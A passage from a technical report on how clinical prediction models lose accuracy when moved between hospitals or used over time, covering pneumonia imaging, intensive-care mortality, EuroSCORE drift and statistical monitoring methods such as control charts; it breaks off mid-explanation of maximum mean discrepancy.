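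The network trained on both sites reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed images, although it did no better than the single-site networks within each hospital. Its score on the mixed images was high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the image, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixed set. A network could easily learn to do this, because Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped it identify the hospital, but most regions of an image were enough on their own.

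To test whether networks use this cue, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
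| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The improvement is clear, but the decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and each AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.09. The network trained on all the original images from both hospitals had the highest AUROC of any network in Indiana, 0.815, so mixing hospitals with very different pneumonia rates did not cancel whatever benefit the more varied data may have had.

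Zech and colleagues also report calibration slopes from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai model at the NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH model at Mount Sinai. These slopes probably come from plots of observed rates against predicted risks, not from the log-odds formula used elsewhere in this report. If so, the nearly thirtyfold difference in prevalence would be enough to produce such extreme values. Part of that difference came from labelling, because Mount Sinai's software counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. Most of Mount Sinai's images also came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

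The same cue exists within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish the two departments without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A model that had learned to associate the scanner with pneumonia could therefore make errors even at Mount Sinai if the departments changed their equipment.

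### Mortality models across American intensive care units

A study of three hospital systems cannot show how much performance models typically lose at a new hospital. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, 2022) used eICU, a public database of American intensive care units that belonged to one remote-care programme in 2014 and 2015. They took the ten hospitals with the most patients, trained a logistic regression at each to predict death in hospital, and tested it at the other nine. Every model used the same 14 inputs and the same number of patients.

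| | Median | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the new hospital | 0.801 | 0.778 to 0.832 |
| Change in AUROC from the home hospital | −0.018 | −0.065 to +0.032 |
| Calibration slope at the new hospital | 0.853 | 0.725 to 0.983 |
| Change in slope from the home hospital | −0.074 | −0.279 to +0.121 |

AUROC typically fell only slightly when models were tested at another hospital, and in more than a quarter of cases it rose. But the risk of a large drop depended on where the model was trained. For models trained at the hospital with the most patients, which had an unusually low death rate, AUROC typically fell by 0.087 and calibration slope by 0.312.

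The slope of 0.853 overstates the effect of moving a model to a new hospital. Since the typical change was −0.074, the slope at the original hospital must already have been around 0.93, so the move accounts for only about half of the shortfall from 1. The rest is probably overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns from too few patients. When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median slope was 0.968 and the AUROC hardly changed. The variety of hospitals in each region may have helped, but the regional models also had three times as many training patients.

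#### Performance by racial group

Singh and colleagues also compared how often the models missed patients who later died, with Black, Hispanic and Asian patients in one group and all other patients in another. The share of deaths missed differed between the groups by a median of about 9 percentage points (interquartile range 4.6 to 16.8), and the group with the higher share varied. These differences did not follow AUROC or calibration, so a hospital that checked only those measures for its patients as a whole would not know whether the model missed deaths equally often in both groups.

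Much of this variation may be chance. One hospital had only 74 patients in the minority group. At the death rates typical of the database, three to seven of them would have died, so missing one more death would raise the share of deaths missed in that group by at least 14 percentage points. With larger regional samples, the median difference fell to 4 points. For models moved from the Midwest to the West, it was 6.4 points (95% confidence interval −7.7 to 17.4). Moving a model between regions changed the differences by anywhere from a 33% decrease to a 65% increase. The study is weak evidence that moving a model makes the differences worse, but it is a good reason to check each group separately at a new hospital.

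### Training on several intensive care databases

All the hospitals in eICU are American. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, combined eICU with MIMIC-IV, from one hospital in Boston, and databases from one Dutch and one Swiss hospital. The combined data covered 334,812 intensive care stays. The researchers trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

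When models were tested on the same database they were trained on, AUROCs were 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. They dropped by as much as 0.2 in other databases. An earlier version of the paper, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), reports that the worst case was a kidney injury model trained on Dutch data and applied to eICU. Models trained on American data transferred best, especially to other American data.

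One of the sepsis models, trained on eICU data, had a higher AUROC in Boston (0.769) than in eICU (0.749), but it still scored 0.055 lower in Boston than a model trained there (0.824). Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that researchers train a local model for comparison whenever they have enough data.

They also trained models on three databases at once and tested them on the fourth. These models did roughly as well as the best model from any single database, which is useful because a hospital does not know in advance which source will work best for it. Their AUROCs were still mostly 0.03 to 0.05 below those of locally trained models, and 0.14 below for kidney injury in Switzerland. The models also often overestimated risk. Training methods designed to make models robust to new hospitals brought no consistent improvement.

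### Recent experiments

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 used newer models, but the losses in performance were much the same. *COMBIO* (2026) describes formulas that combine routine laboratory results into a single risk score. The researchers derived formulas for death and sepsis from MIMIC data and applied them unchanged to eICU. The AUROCs were 0.698 and 0.708. The calibration slopes were 0.69 and 0.70, so the formulas clearly exaggerated the differences in risk between patients.

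A model can also be poorly calibrated at a new site for reasons unrelated to the site. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) tested a neural network that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram. Among 4,092 patients at an outside site, its AUROC was 0.878, but its average predicted risk was 28.4% when only 8.7% had the condition. The calibration slope was 1.06 and the intercept −2.01. The researchers attributed the error to their training method, which used extra copies of the rare positive cases. A correction fitted entirely on data from the development side lowered the average predicted risk at the outside site to 8.6% and brought the intercept to 0.02. This is convincing evidence for their explanation, because such a correction would be unlikely to fix an error caused by differences between institutions.

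*When Validation Fails* (2025) reports the worst of the recent results, for a model that predicts blood pressure from health records. In MIMIC-III, an older Boston database, the model explained about 25% of the variation in systolic pressure (R² = 0.248). In eICU, a version restricted to the 16 inputs that both databases record had an R² of −0.115, so it was less accurate than predicting the average pressure for every patient.

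Developers now also pretrain large models on health records to teach them general patterns before training them for a particular prediction. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that the largest of its three models predicted bladder cancer in American records with an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.819 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. For acute coronary syndrome, the figures were 0.950 and 0.899. Higher accuracy in one population does not establish that a pretrained model would lose less accuracy in another. In Zech and colleagues' experiment with altered pneumonia rates, the networks with the highest AUROCs on data from their training hospitals had the lowest AUROCs in Indiana.

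*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared how well simple and complex models transferred between a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV. Logistic regression and similarly simple models transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns. The researchers recommend complex models only for hospitals with large datasets of their own, and outside models or data only where local data are scarce. Because the study covered only two sites, its results are a reason for caution rather than the basis for a general rule.

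### How large the losses are

In published external validations of machine-learned intensive care scores, the AUROC has fallen by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. Singh and colleagues found a median loss of 0.018, about half that average. Rockenschaub and colleagues report a far larger loss of about 0.2, but that is their worst result.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a review of models that predict death in intensive care, found higher pooled AUROCs in single-hospital studies than in multicentre ones. One explanation it gives is that single-hospital studies often tested their models only on patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data. This is more likely than its other explanation, that patients within one hospital are more alike, because similarity would normally make patients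 harder to rank and so lower the AUROC.

Moving a model to another hospital harms its calibration more often than its ability to rank patients by risk. The electrocardiogram model ranked outside patients well but greatly overestimated their risk, and Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that models often need recalibration even when their AUROC is stable. Poor ranking is harder to repair. Recalibration could correct the calibration slopes of about 0.7 in *COMBIO*, but it could not reverse the Dutch kidney injury model's 0.2 loss in ranking performance.

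### Which differences between hospitals predict the loss

Singh and colleagues measured how much patient data differed between every pair of hospitals. All the pairs differed significantly, but the size of the difference was only weakly correlated with the loss in AUROC or calibration. The hospitals' region, size and teaching status did not fully account for the differences in the data. A hospital that compares its patients' data with the development data may therefore be unable to predict reliably, before a test, whether a model will fail.

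Patient records can differ between hospitals even when outcome rates are similar. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) describes a model developed in four hospitals for testing in two others. One-year mortality was 24.4% in the development hospitals and 26.5% in the larger test hospital, but the median patient had 25 laboratory entries in the development hospitals and only 15 in that test hospital.

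Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that good performance at a new hospital depended on including compatible hospitals in the training data, which seems to matter more than any single characteristic. They suggest that earlier researchers found little loss of performance between regions of eICU because the database has 208 hospitals, so almost every test hospital has a close match in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but a hospital cannot use it to recognise a compatible hospital beforehand.

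The choice of outcome also affects how well a model transfers. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. They had performed excellently on data from many institutions but did much worse at one hospital, where models built locally by the same method did well. The researchers point out that a child's place of care depends on beds, nurses and local protocols as well as on illness. A model that accurately estimates how ill a child is can therefore still mispredict where the child will receive care.

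*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) gives some support for the idea that outcomes closer to the patient's biology transfer better. Its model transferred best for kidney and metabolic complications, although the AUROCs for kidney disease were only 0.694 and 0.668 in two outside cohorts, compared with a median of 0.740 across all outcomes where it was developed. Rockenschaub and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this idea. Their largest loss in performance was for acute kidney injury, even though they defined it by a fixed rule based on blood creatinine and urine output. Recorded rates of acute kidney injury ranged from 18.6% in the Dutch hospital to 41.7% in Boston, perhaps partly because hospitals differ in how often they measure creatinine and urine output.

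### Why research databases can mislead

Before researchers can move a model between hospital databases, they have to harmonise the databases by translating each hospital's records into the same variables and units. A hospital that installed the model would have to do this translation itself. Lasko and colleagues note that two institutions can use the same international coding system for laboratory tests and still give equivalent tests different codes. Without careful translation, the model would receive the wrong inputs or none, so an experiment on harmonised data can understate the loss of performance.

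Selection can have the same effect. Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded stays with more than 12 hours without a measurement. For sepsis, they also dropped 80 of eICU's hospitals because these had no recorded cases, probably a sign of poor recording. Their models used vital signs, laboratory results and a few basic facts such as age, but not medications or procedures. A model that relies on doctors' orders, as the first Epic model does, might lose more performance in a new hospital.

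Harmonisation can also overstate the loss in performance. If a database lacks an input, researchers often fill in a typical value for every patient, so the model goes without information that a real hospital might have. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on MIMIC data in which seven inputs were missing and were filled in. The AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.58, close to chance, whereas published kidney models have reached 0.80 to 0.90 in outside cohorts that measured all their inputs. The poor result is therefore relevant mainly to hospitals that do not record those seven inputs. Missing inputs do not always explain poor performance, however. The blood pressure model in *When Validation Fails* did even worse when the researchers kept only the inputs that both databases contained.

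The definition of the outcome may also differ between databases. Sepsis requires a suspected infection, which Rockenschaub and colleagues identified in the Dutch and Boston data from antibiotics together with a laboratory culture. The Swiss database and eICU had few or no records of cultures, so the researchers used antibiotics alone there. Some of the measured loss of performance for sepsis may therefore come from this difference in definition. The four databases also cover different years between 2003 and 2019, so testing a model in another hospital may also have meant testing it on a different period of medical practice.

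## Experiments that train on earlier years and test on later ones

Researchers can use stored records to simulate how a model ages, by training it on patients from one period and testing it on patients the same hospitals treated later. This requires the true treatment dates, which public databases often don't include. The curators of MIMIC-III, for example, shifted each patient's dates by a random offset to protect privacy. Most researchers who used it therefore split the patients at random, so the training and test patients came from the same mix of years.

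Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years and measured how much dividing patients at random overstates a model's performance. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict death in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.82 when they divided patients at random, but averaged 0.76 when they trained it only on years before the test year.

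### A scan of 1,010 prediction tasks

Even with the right dates, a model may score lower on later patients only because their outcomes are harder to predict. Ji and colleagues therefore compared logistic regressions trained on the previous year and on the current one, testing both on current patients. They counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

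The data were insurance claims for over 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The 242 outcomes were 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 types of procedure. Each model used the past 30 days of records to predict whether an outcome would occur in the next three months.

For the population as a whole, 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) had shifted. Of those, 62 were in 2020, the first pandemic year, when about a quarter of the 242 outcomes shifted. Only about 5% of the tasks from earlier years had shifted, so in an ordinary year a one-year-old model was nearly always about as good as a new one. But small losses can add up. A model that lost 0.008 of AUROC every year would never count as shifted in this scan, yet it would be 0.04 behind after five years.

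Before 2020, 32 of the 36 shifts concerned laboratory results, and some of these came from a change in how results were recorded. One such outcome was a low estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating this rate, and results from the new formula had their own code. A model trained on 2017 data could correctly predict poor kidney function in 2018 and still count as wrong because the result appeared under the new code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six codes into one outcome, the models trained on 2017 and 2018 data both had an AUROC of about 0.91 in 2018.

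Other shifts came from changes in care or payment. In one example of concept shift, the share of patients who had an inpatient consultation fell in 2019 from 0.52% to 0.35% overall, but from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a decision by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to stop paying for such consultations.

#### What the 93% means

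Ji and colleagues also looked for subgroups in which the older model did worse, and found at least one in 93.0% of the tasks. For each patient, they checked which model's predicted risk was closer to the actual outcome. They then trained a decision tree to identify patients for whom the newer model was closer, and compared the two models' AUROCs within that subgroup, using patients held back from training.

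The tree defined subgroups by the outcome as well as the inputs. Ji and colleagues give the example of a cancer screening programme that lowers its starting age from 50 to 45. A model trained before the change would miss the cancers that screening now finds in people aged 45 to 50, so the affected subgroup would be people of that age diagnosed with cancer. A hospital could identify this subgroup only after the outcomes were known, so it could not use the subgroup to warn a clinician about a particular patient beforehand.

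Using the outcome also makes a subgroup easy to find. Any two models disagree about some patients, even if they were trained on different patients from the same year. The tree can select patients with the outcome for whom the newer model predicted a higher risk than the older one, and patients without the outcome for whom it predicted a lower risk. The newer model ranks patients in that subgroup better almost by construction, and the advantage will carry over to held-out patients because both models are fixed.

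Ji and colleagues checked for one outcome whether the disagreement between models was just noise. The 2015 and 2016 models disagreed with each other more than two models trained on different selections of 2016 patients did, so the disagreement was not all noise. Even so, the 93.0% is better read as an upper limit on the share of outcomes with a subgroup harmed by shift than as an estimate of it. The 9.7% may be too low, because an average over all patients can hide a serious loss in a small group.

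### A change of record system

Nestor and colleagues studied a much larger change in codes. In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data replaced its intensive care record system. The new system gave every measurement a new code, so heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that had learned to use item 211 no longer received heart rates, although nurses still measured them.

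The researchers used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict death in intensive care and stays of more than three days. For each test year, they retrained four kinds of model on all earlier years. One version of the models used the 181 original codes. Another used 68 groups into which clinical experts had sorted the codes, so that the old and new codes for heart rate counted as one input. The table gives the results for death. The largest fall is the difference between the first test year, 2003, and the worst later year.

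| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest fall, original codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For long stays, grouping reduced the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03, so most of the loss came from not translating the codes. Annual retraining did not prevent the loss, because just after the switch nearly all the training data still used the old codes. Only GRU-D, which is designed to handle missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data.

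Grouping the codes required experts who knew this database. An automatic method that matched the codes' descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. The experiment is strong evidence that a change of record system can make a model fail suddenly, but it provides less evidence about slower changes in patients and treatment.

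### Risks that drift while the ranking holds

Slower changes tend to affect the accuracy of the predicted risks more than how patients are ranked by risk. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven kinds of model on admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. The AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, according to Van Calster and colleagues, but all seven models overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The error grew steadily for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

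Over the same years, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If this had been a pure prevalence shift, the calibration intercept of every model that was well calibrated in 2003 would have fallen by about 0.23. The random forest and neural network did not drift this way, so something else must have changed too. Davis and colleagues link the differences between model types to changes in how strongly the inputs were associated with kidney injury.

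*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis based on the same hospital system, found the same advantage for random forests and neural networks when predicting death within 30 days of admission. But a 2025 review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, describes a study of hospital readmission with the opposite result. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. These results don't support a general rule about which type of model degrades least over time.

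#### Heart surgery became safer

EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery, is a well-known example of calibration drift. Its developers built it in 1999 with data from 14,781 patients in eight European countries. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The model went from predicting 1.4 times the actual number of deaths to 2.7 times. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

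Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, attribute the drift to a continuous fall in mortality even though patients were becoming higher-risk. Better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare may explain both trends, since they save lives and can make surgeons more willing to operate on sicker patients. An ageing population alone cannot explain the higher predictions, because they also rose within a single age group. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of national British data from 2002 to 2016, found that the average EuroSCORE of patients in their seventies rose from 7.9 to 10.6, while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

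The mix of patients thus shifted toward higher predicted risk, while the risk for given inputs fell. If the ratio of actual to predicted deaths had stayed at its 2001 level, about 5.6% of patients would have died in 2011, twice the actual figure. A model recalibrated to the 2001 death rate would therefore have been badly out of date ten years later.

EuroSCORE II, developed with data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries, replaced the original in 2012. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations between 2013 and 2019. EuroSCORE II also predicted too many deaths, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was between 0.50 and 0.95 in each three-month period. But its performance did not change substantially over the seven years, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%.

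The error was present from the start and did not grow, so it looks more like a difference between Dutch hospitals and the development hospitals than like drift. But it could also have arisen between the collection of the development data and 2013, and the Dutch data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. More than a third of the patients also lacked at least one value, which the researchers had to estimate.

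#### Recent experiments

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) describes models that predict death, each trained on a single year of data between 2008 and 2017 from Hong Kong's public hospitals. All were tested on the same patients from 2018, so differences in performance cannot be due to one test year being harder than another. The AUROC was 0.852 for the 2008 model and 0.878 for the 2017 model, a difference of 0.026. The 2013 model had the highest AUROC, 0.881, so newer data were not always better.

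*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) tested a system that reads emergency department notes. The system was trained on notes from 2012 to 2017, and over the following four years its sensitivity at the same hospital fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. The four-year average partly hides a dip in sensitivity around the first half of 2020.

*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports an AUROC of 0.88 in 152 later patients but a calibration slope of only 0.58. Neither the six inputs nor the rate of severe thirst differed significantly from the development data, so overfitting to the 928 development patients is at least as likely a cause of the low slope as change over time. Testing only on later patients cannot distinguish between these two causes.

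### Place and time in the same data

To compare institutional and operational shift directly, researchers need records from several hospitals and several periods, so that they can change the hospital or the period while holding the other constant. In *Geographic and temporal validity of prediction models*, Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2016) made this comparison with 14,857 heart failure patients in 90 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. About half were in hospital between 1999 and 2001, and the rest in 2004 and 2005. Their model used 11 inputs to predict death within a year.

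To test the model across hospitals, the researchers trained it on 89 hospitals and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each hospital. To test it over time, they trained it on the earlier patients and tested it on the later ones. The ranges in the table are 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the true value for a new hospital 95% of the time.

| Test | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
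|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital, 1999–2001 | 0.752 (0.644 to 0.859) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.29) |
| New hospital, 2004–05 | 0.754 (0.689 to 0.819) | 0.02 (−0.42 to 0.45) | 0.96 (0.70 to 1.23) |
| Later period, all hospitals | 0.745 | −0.12 | 0.98 |

On average, changing the hospital or the period did not worsen the model's ranking of patients by risk. The AUROC was also 0.745 for new patients from the same hospitals and period, and it stayed at 0.745 when Austin and colleagues changed both. The average predicted risk was less accurate in the later period than at new hospitals. In the later period, the odds of death were about 11% lower than predicted, while the errors at new hospitals nearly cancelled out.

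But a hospital needs to know how a model will perform on its own patients, and for a single hospital, differences between hospitals mattered more than changes over time. In 2004 and 2005, the true odds of death at a new hospital could plausibly have been anywhere from 34% lower to 57% higher than predicted. Both limits are several times larger than the error due to time. The wide range of AUROCs is harder to interpret, because it partly reflects how similar each hospital's patients were to one another, and Austin and colleagues did not train a local model at each hospital for comparison.

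The comparison includes 90 hospitals but only one step in time, so it can estimate variation between hospitals but not between five-year periods. The later group also included patients with earlier admissions for heart failure, whom the first phase had excluded, so the error of −0.12 is not purely an effect of time. A model trained on 89 hospitals in one province also probably performs better at a new hospital than a model trained at a single hospital.

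*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (2026), a British study of this long-term lung condition, gives results for later patients and for two regions that the researchers left out of part of the training data. The results depended on the region.

| Test | AUROC | Calibration intercept (95% confidence interval) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later patients | 0.793 | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.34) | 0.99 |
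| North East England | 0.786 | 0.00 (−0.25 to 0.34) | 1.01 |
| London | 0.803 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.61) | 0.93 |

Again the ranking hardly changed. The actual odds of the outcome were about a third higher than predicted in later patients and nearly 60% higher in London. In the North East the best estimate was no error, but the interval is wide enough to include an error as large as the one in later patients. The researchers suggest that the outcome had become more common over time.

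#### Whether one shift is generally worse

The largest typical losses in ranking performance are small, both over time and between hospitals. The Hong Kong model lost 0.026 of AUROC over nine years, and models moved between American intensive care units typically lost 0.018. The worst losses are also comparable, at about 0.2 for the Dutch kidney injury model in American hospitals and 0.29 for the random forest after Boston's change of record system. The two figures in each pair come from different experiments, and some figures are falls while others are gaps, so the differences between them mean little.

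Differences between hospitals and changes over time can both make a model's predicted risks much too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is usually more vulnerable than ranking to both kinds of shift. They cite a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which was tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. In a new group, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. EuroSCORE's ratio fell from about 0.73 to 0.37 in ten years, a large change but well within that range.

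How well a model holds up also depends on the outcome it predicts. Models of kidney injury kept their ranking ability for nine years in the veterans' hospitals, while the Dutch model lost much of its ranking ability when it was used elsewhere. Yet *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, describes an intensive care model whose AUROC stayed above 0.80 in later patients and in other places. Outcomes that depend on a billing rule or a laboratory code can change abruptly from one year to the next, as inpatient consultations and kidney results did in Ji and colleagues' scan.

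These results do not justify a general ranking of the two shifts. Researchers could compare the two shifts in more studies, since 29 of the 56 reports in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer models, included both later patients and patients from other places. But a test on later patients at another hospital changes both the time and the hospital, so each study would have to report the two changes separately.

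Any ranking of the two kinds of shift would also depend on how many years count as equivalent to a move between hospitals, and on how different the hospitals are. Researchers can even classify the same shift either way. Nestor and colleagues treated Boston's change of record system as a change over time, but earlier researchers had used it as a stand-in for moving a model to another institution.

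## Tests of methods for detecting shift

A hospital can test for institutional shift before deployment, using past patients whose outcomes it already knows. It has to look for operational shift among current patients, whose outcomes it learns only after the label delay. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Testing whether a model works in a new place usually happens once, before deployment, while monitoring for changes over time continues for as long as the model is in use.

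### Monitoring with outcomes

The simplest check compares the number of patients who had the outcome with the number the model predicted:

observed-to-expected ratio = patients with the outcome / sum of the predicted risks

A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are right on average. If sicker patients arrive and the model correctly gives them higher risks, both numbers rise and the ratio stays at 1. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome, and near 0% for patients of whom 25% do. If the two groups were the same size, the ratio would be 1. A hospital should therefore track the calibration slope as well.

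How soon a change becomes visible depends on the number of events. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a week and its model predicts an average risk of death of 3%, or 30 deaths a week. By chance alone, such a count varies with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of its expected value, here about 5.5. If the hospital investigates any excess of two standard deviations, then

expected events needed = (2 / relative change)²

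| Change in deaths | Time | Expected | Observed | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 week | 30 | 60 | 5.5 |
| 20% rise | 1 week | 30 | 36 | 1.1 |
| 20% rise | 3.3 weeks | 100 | 120 | 2.0 |
| 5% rise | 1 year | 1,560 | 1,638 | 2.0 |

A doubling of deaths is obvious within a week, but a 20% rise takes more than three weeks to reach the limit. Even then, the observed count will fall short of the limit about half the time, because it varies around 120. For an 80% chance of detection, the hospital needs about 210 expected deaths, or seven weeks. If the model predicts death within 14 days, label delay adds another two weeks while the hospital waits for the last patients' outcomes.

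Smaller groups take proportionally longer to accumulate the same number of expected deaths. A hospital with 100 admissions a week would need 33 weeks to reach 100 expected deaths, and so would the larger hospital if the rise affected only a tenth of its patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that a shortage of recorded outcomes makes declines in performance hard to detect in such subgroups.

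As the last row of the table shows, the same hospital could test the model on a year of past records and find an error of only 5% before any patient depended on it. Such a test still misses problems in the live data pipeline, which silent running can reveal.

#### Control charts

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals monitor models with control charts, which factories have long used to check their products. A control chart plots a measure over time and triggers an alarm when the measure crosses a limit. The limit is meant to separate random variation from changes that have a cause worth finding. A limit further from the average produces fewer false alarms but detects real changes later. With a limit of two standard deviations, a chart of the weekly deaths above would produce one or two false alarms a year.

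A chart that judges each week separately is poor at finding a 20% rise, which adds only about one standard deviation per week. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds the evidence up instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends it for small, gradual changes, which methods that compare separate windows of time tend to miss. After each patient, the chart's value changes as follows:

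new value = the larger of 0 and (old value + *W*)

*W* measures how much better the patient's outcome fits a suspected change than it fits the model's prediction. If the suspected change is a doubling of the odds, and the patient's predicted risk is *p*, then

*W* = ln(2 / (1 + *p*)) if the patient has the outcome

*W* = −ln(1 + *p*) if not

For a patient with a predicted risk of 3%, a death adds 0.66 and survival subtracts 0.03. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, a death adds only 0.29, because it was already predicted to be as likely as survival, and survival subtracts 0.41. Over 1,000 patients with a 3% risk, these steps add up to about −9 on average if the predictions are right, so the chart stays close to 0, and to about +11 if the odds of death have doubled.

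The same chart can monitor a model's outputs when outcomes are missing. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* applies it to AI systems that read scans. A separate model uses facts such as age and sex to estimate how likely the AI system is to report each finding. One chart then tests for a doubling of the odds and another for a halving.

Feng and colleagues demonstrate control charts in a simulation of a model that predicts blood pressure 15 minutes ahead. After the thirtieth patient, they slightly changed the patients' average starting pressure and made a larger change in how the inputs related to later pressure. An alarm followed five patients later. Detection would be slower for most clinical models, because they predict rare yes-or-no outcomes that take far longer than 15 minutes to observe. The researchers set each of the three charts to a 5% false alarm rate,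 so if the charts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%.

#### Tracking calibration

Hospitals can also recalculate calibration at regular intervals. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted 28-day survival for COVID-19 patients in New York City. The models were less well calibrated for later patients than for those used in development, so the monitoring system checked calibration in a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the models whenever the error exceeded a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals. However, because the outcome takes 28 days to observe, the newest complete window is always at least four weeks old.

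Feng and colleagues suggest using a substitute outcome that is known sooner. A hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could monitor how well it predicts 5-day survival, and treat a decline as an early warning. Kopanitsa recommends tracking rolling calibration slopes or intercepts rather than relying on the AUROC or the number of alerts, and argues that delayed or partial outcomes are enough for periodic checks. None of these methods solves the problem that alerts can change the outcomes and make an accurate model look wrong.

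### Monitoring without outcomes

A hospital has a patient's inputs as soon as the model runs, so it can compare recent patients with earlier ones without waiting for outcomes. It could test each input separately, such as by comparing the average age or the spread of lactate results. But with many inputs, some will differ by chance, and correcting for the number of tests makes real changes harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in how inputs occur together. For example, fever might shift from younger patients to older ones while the age distribution and the overall rate of fever stay the same.

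Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It starts from a measure of similarity between two patients, which is 1 if their inputs are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. Then

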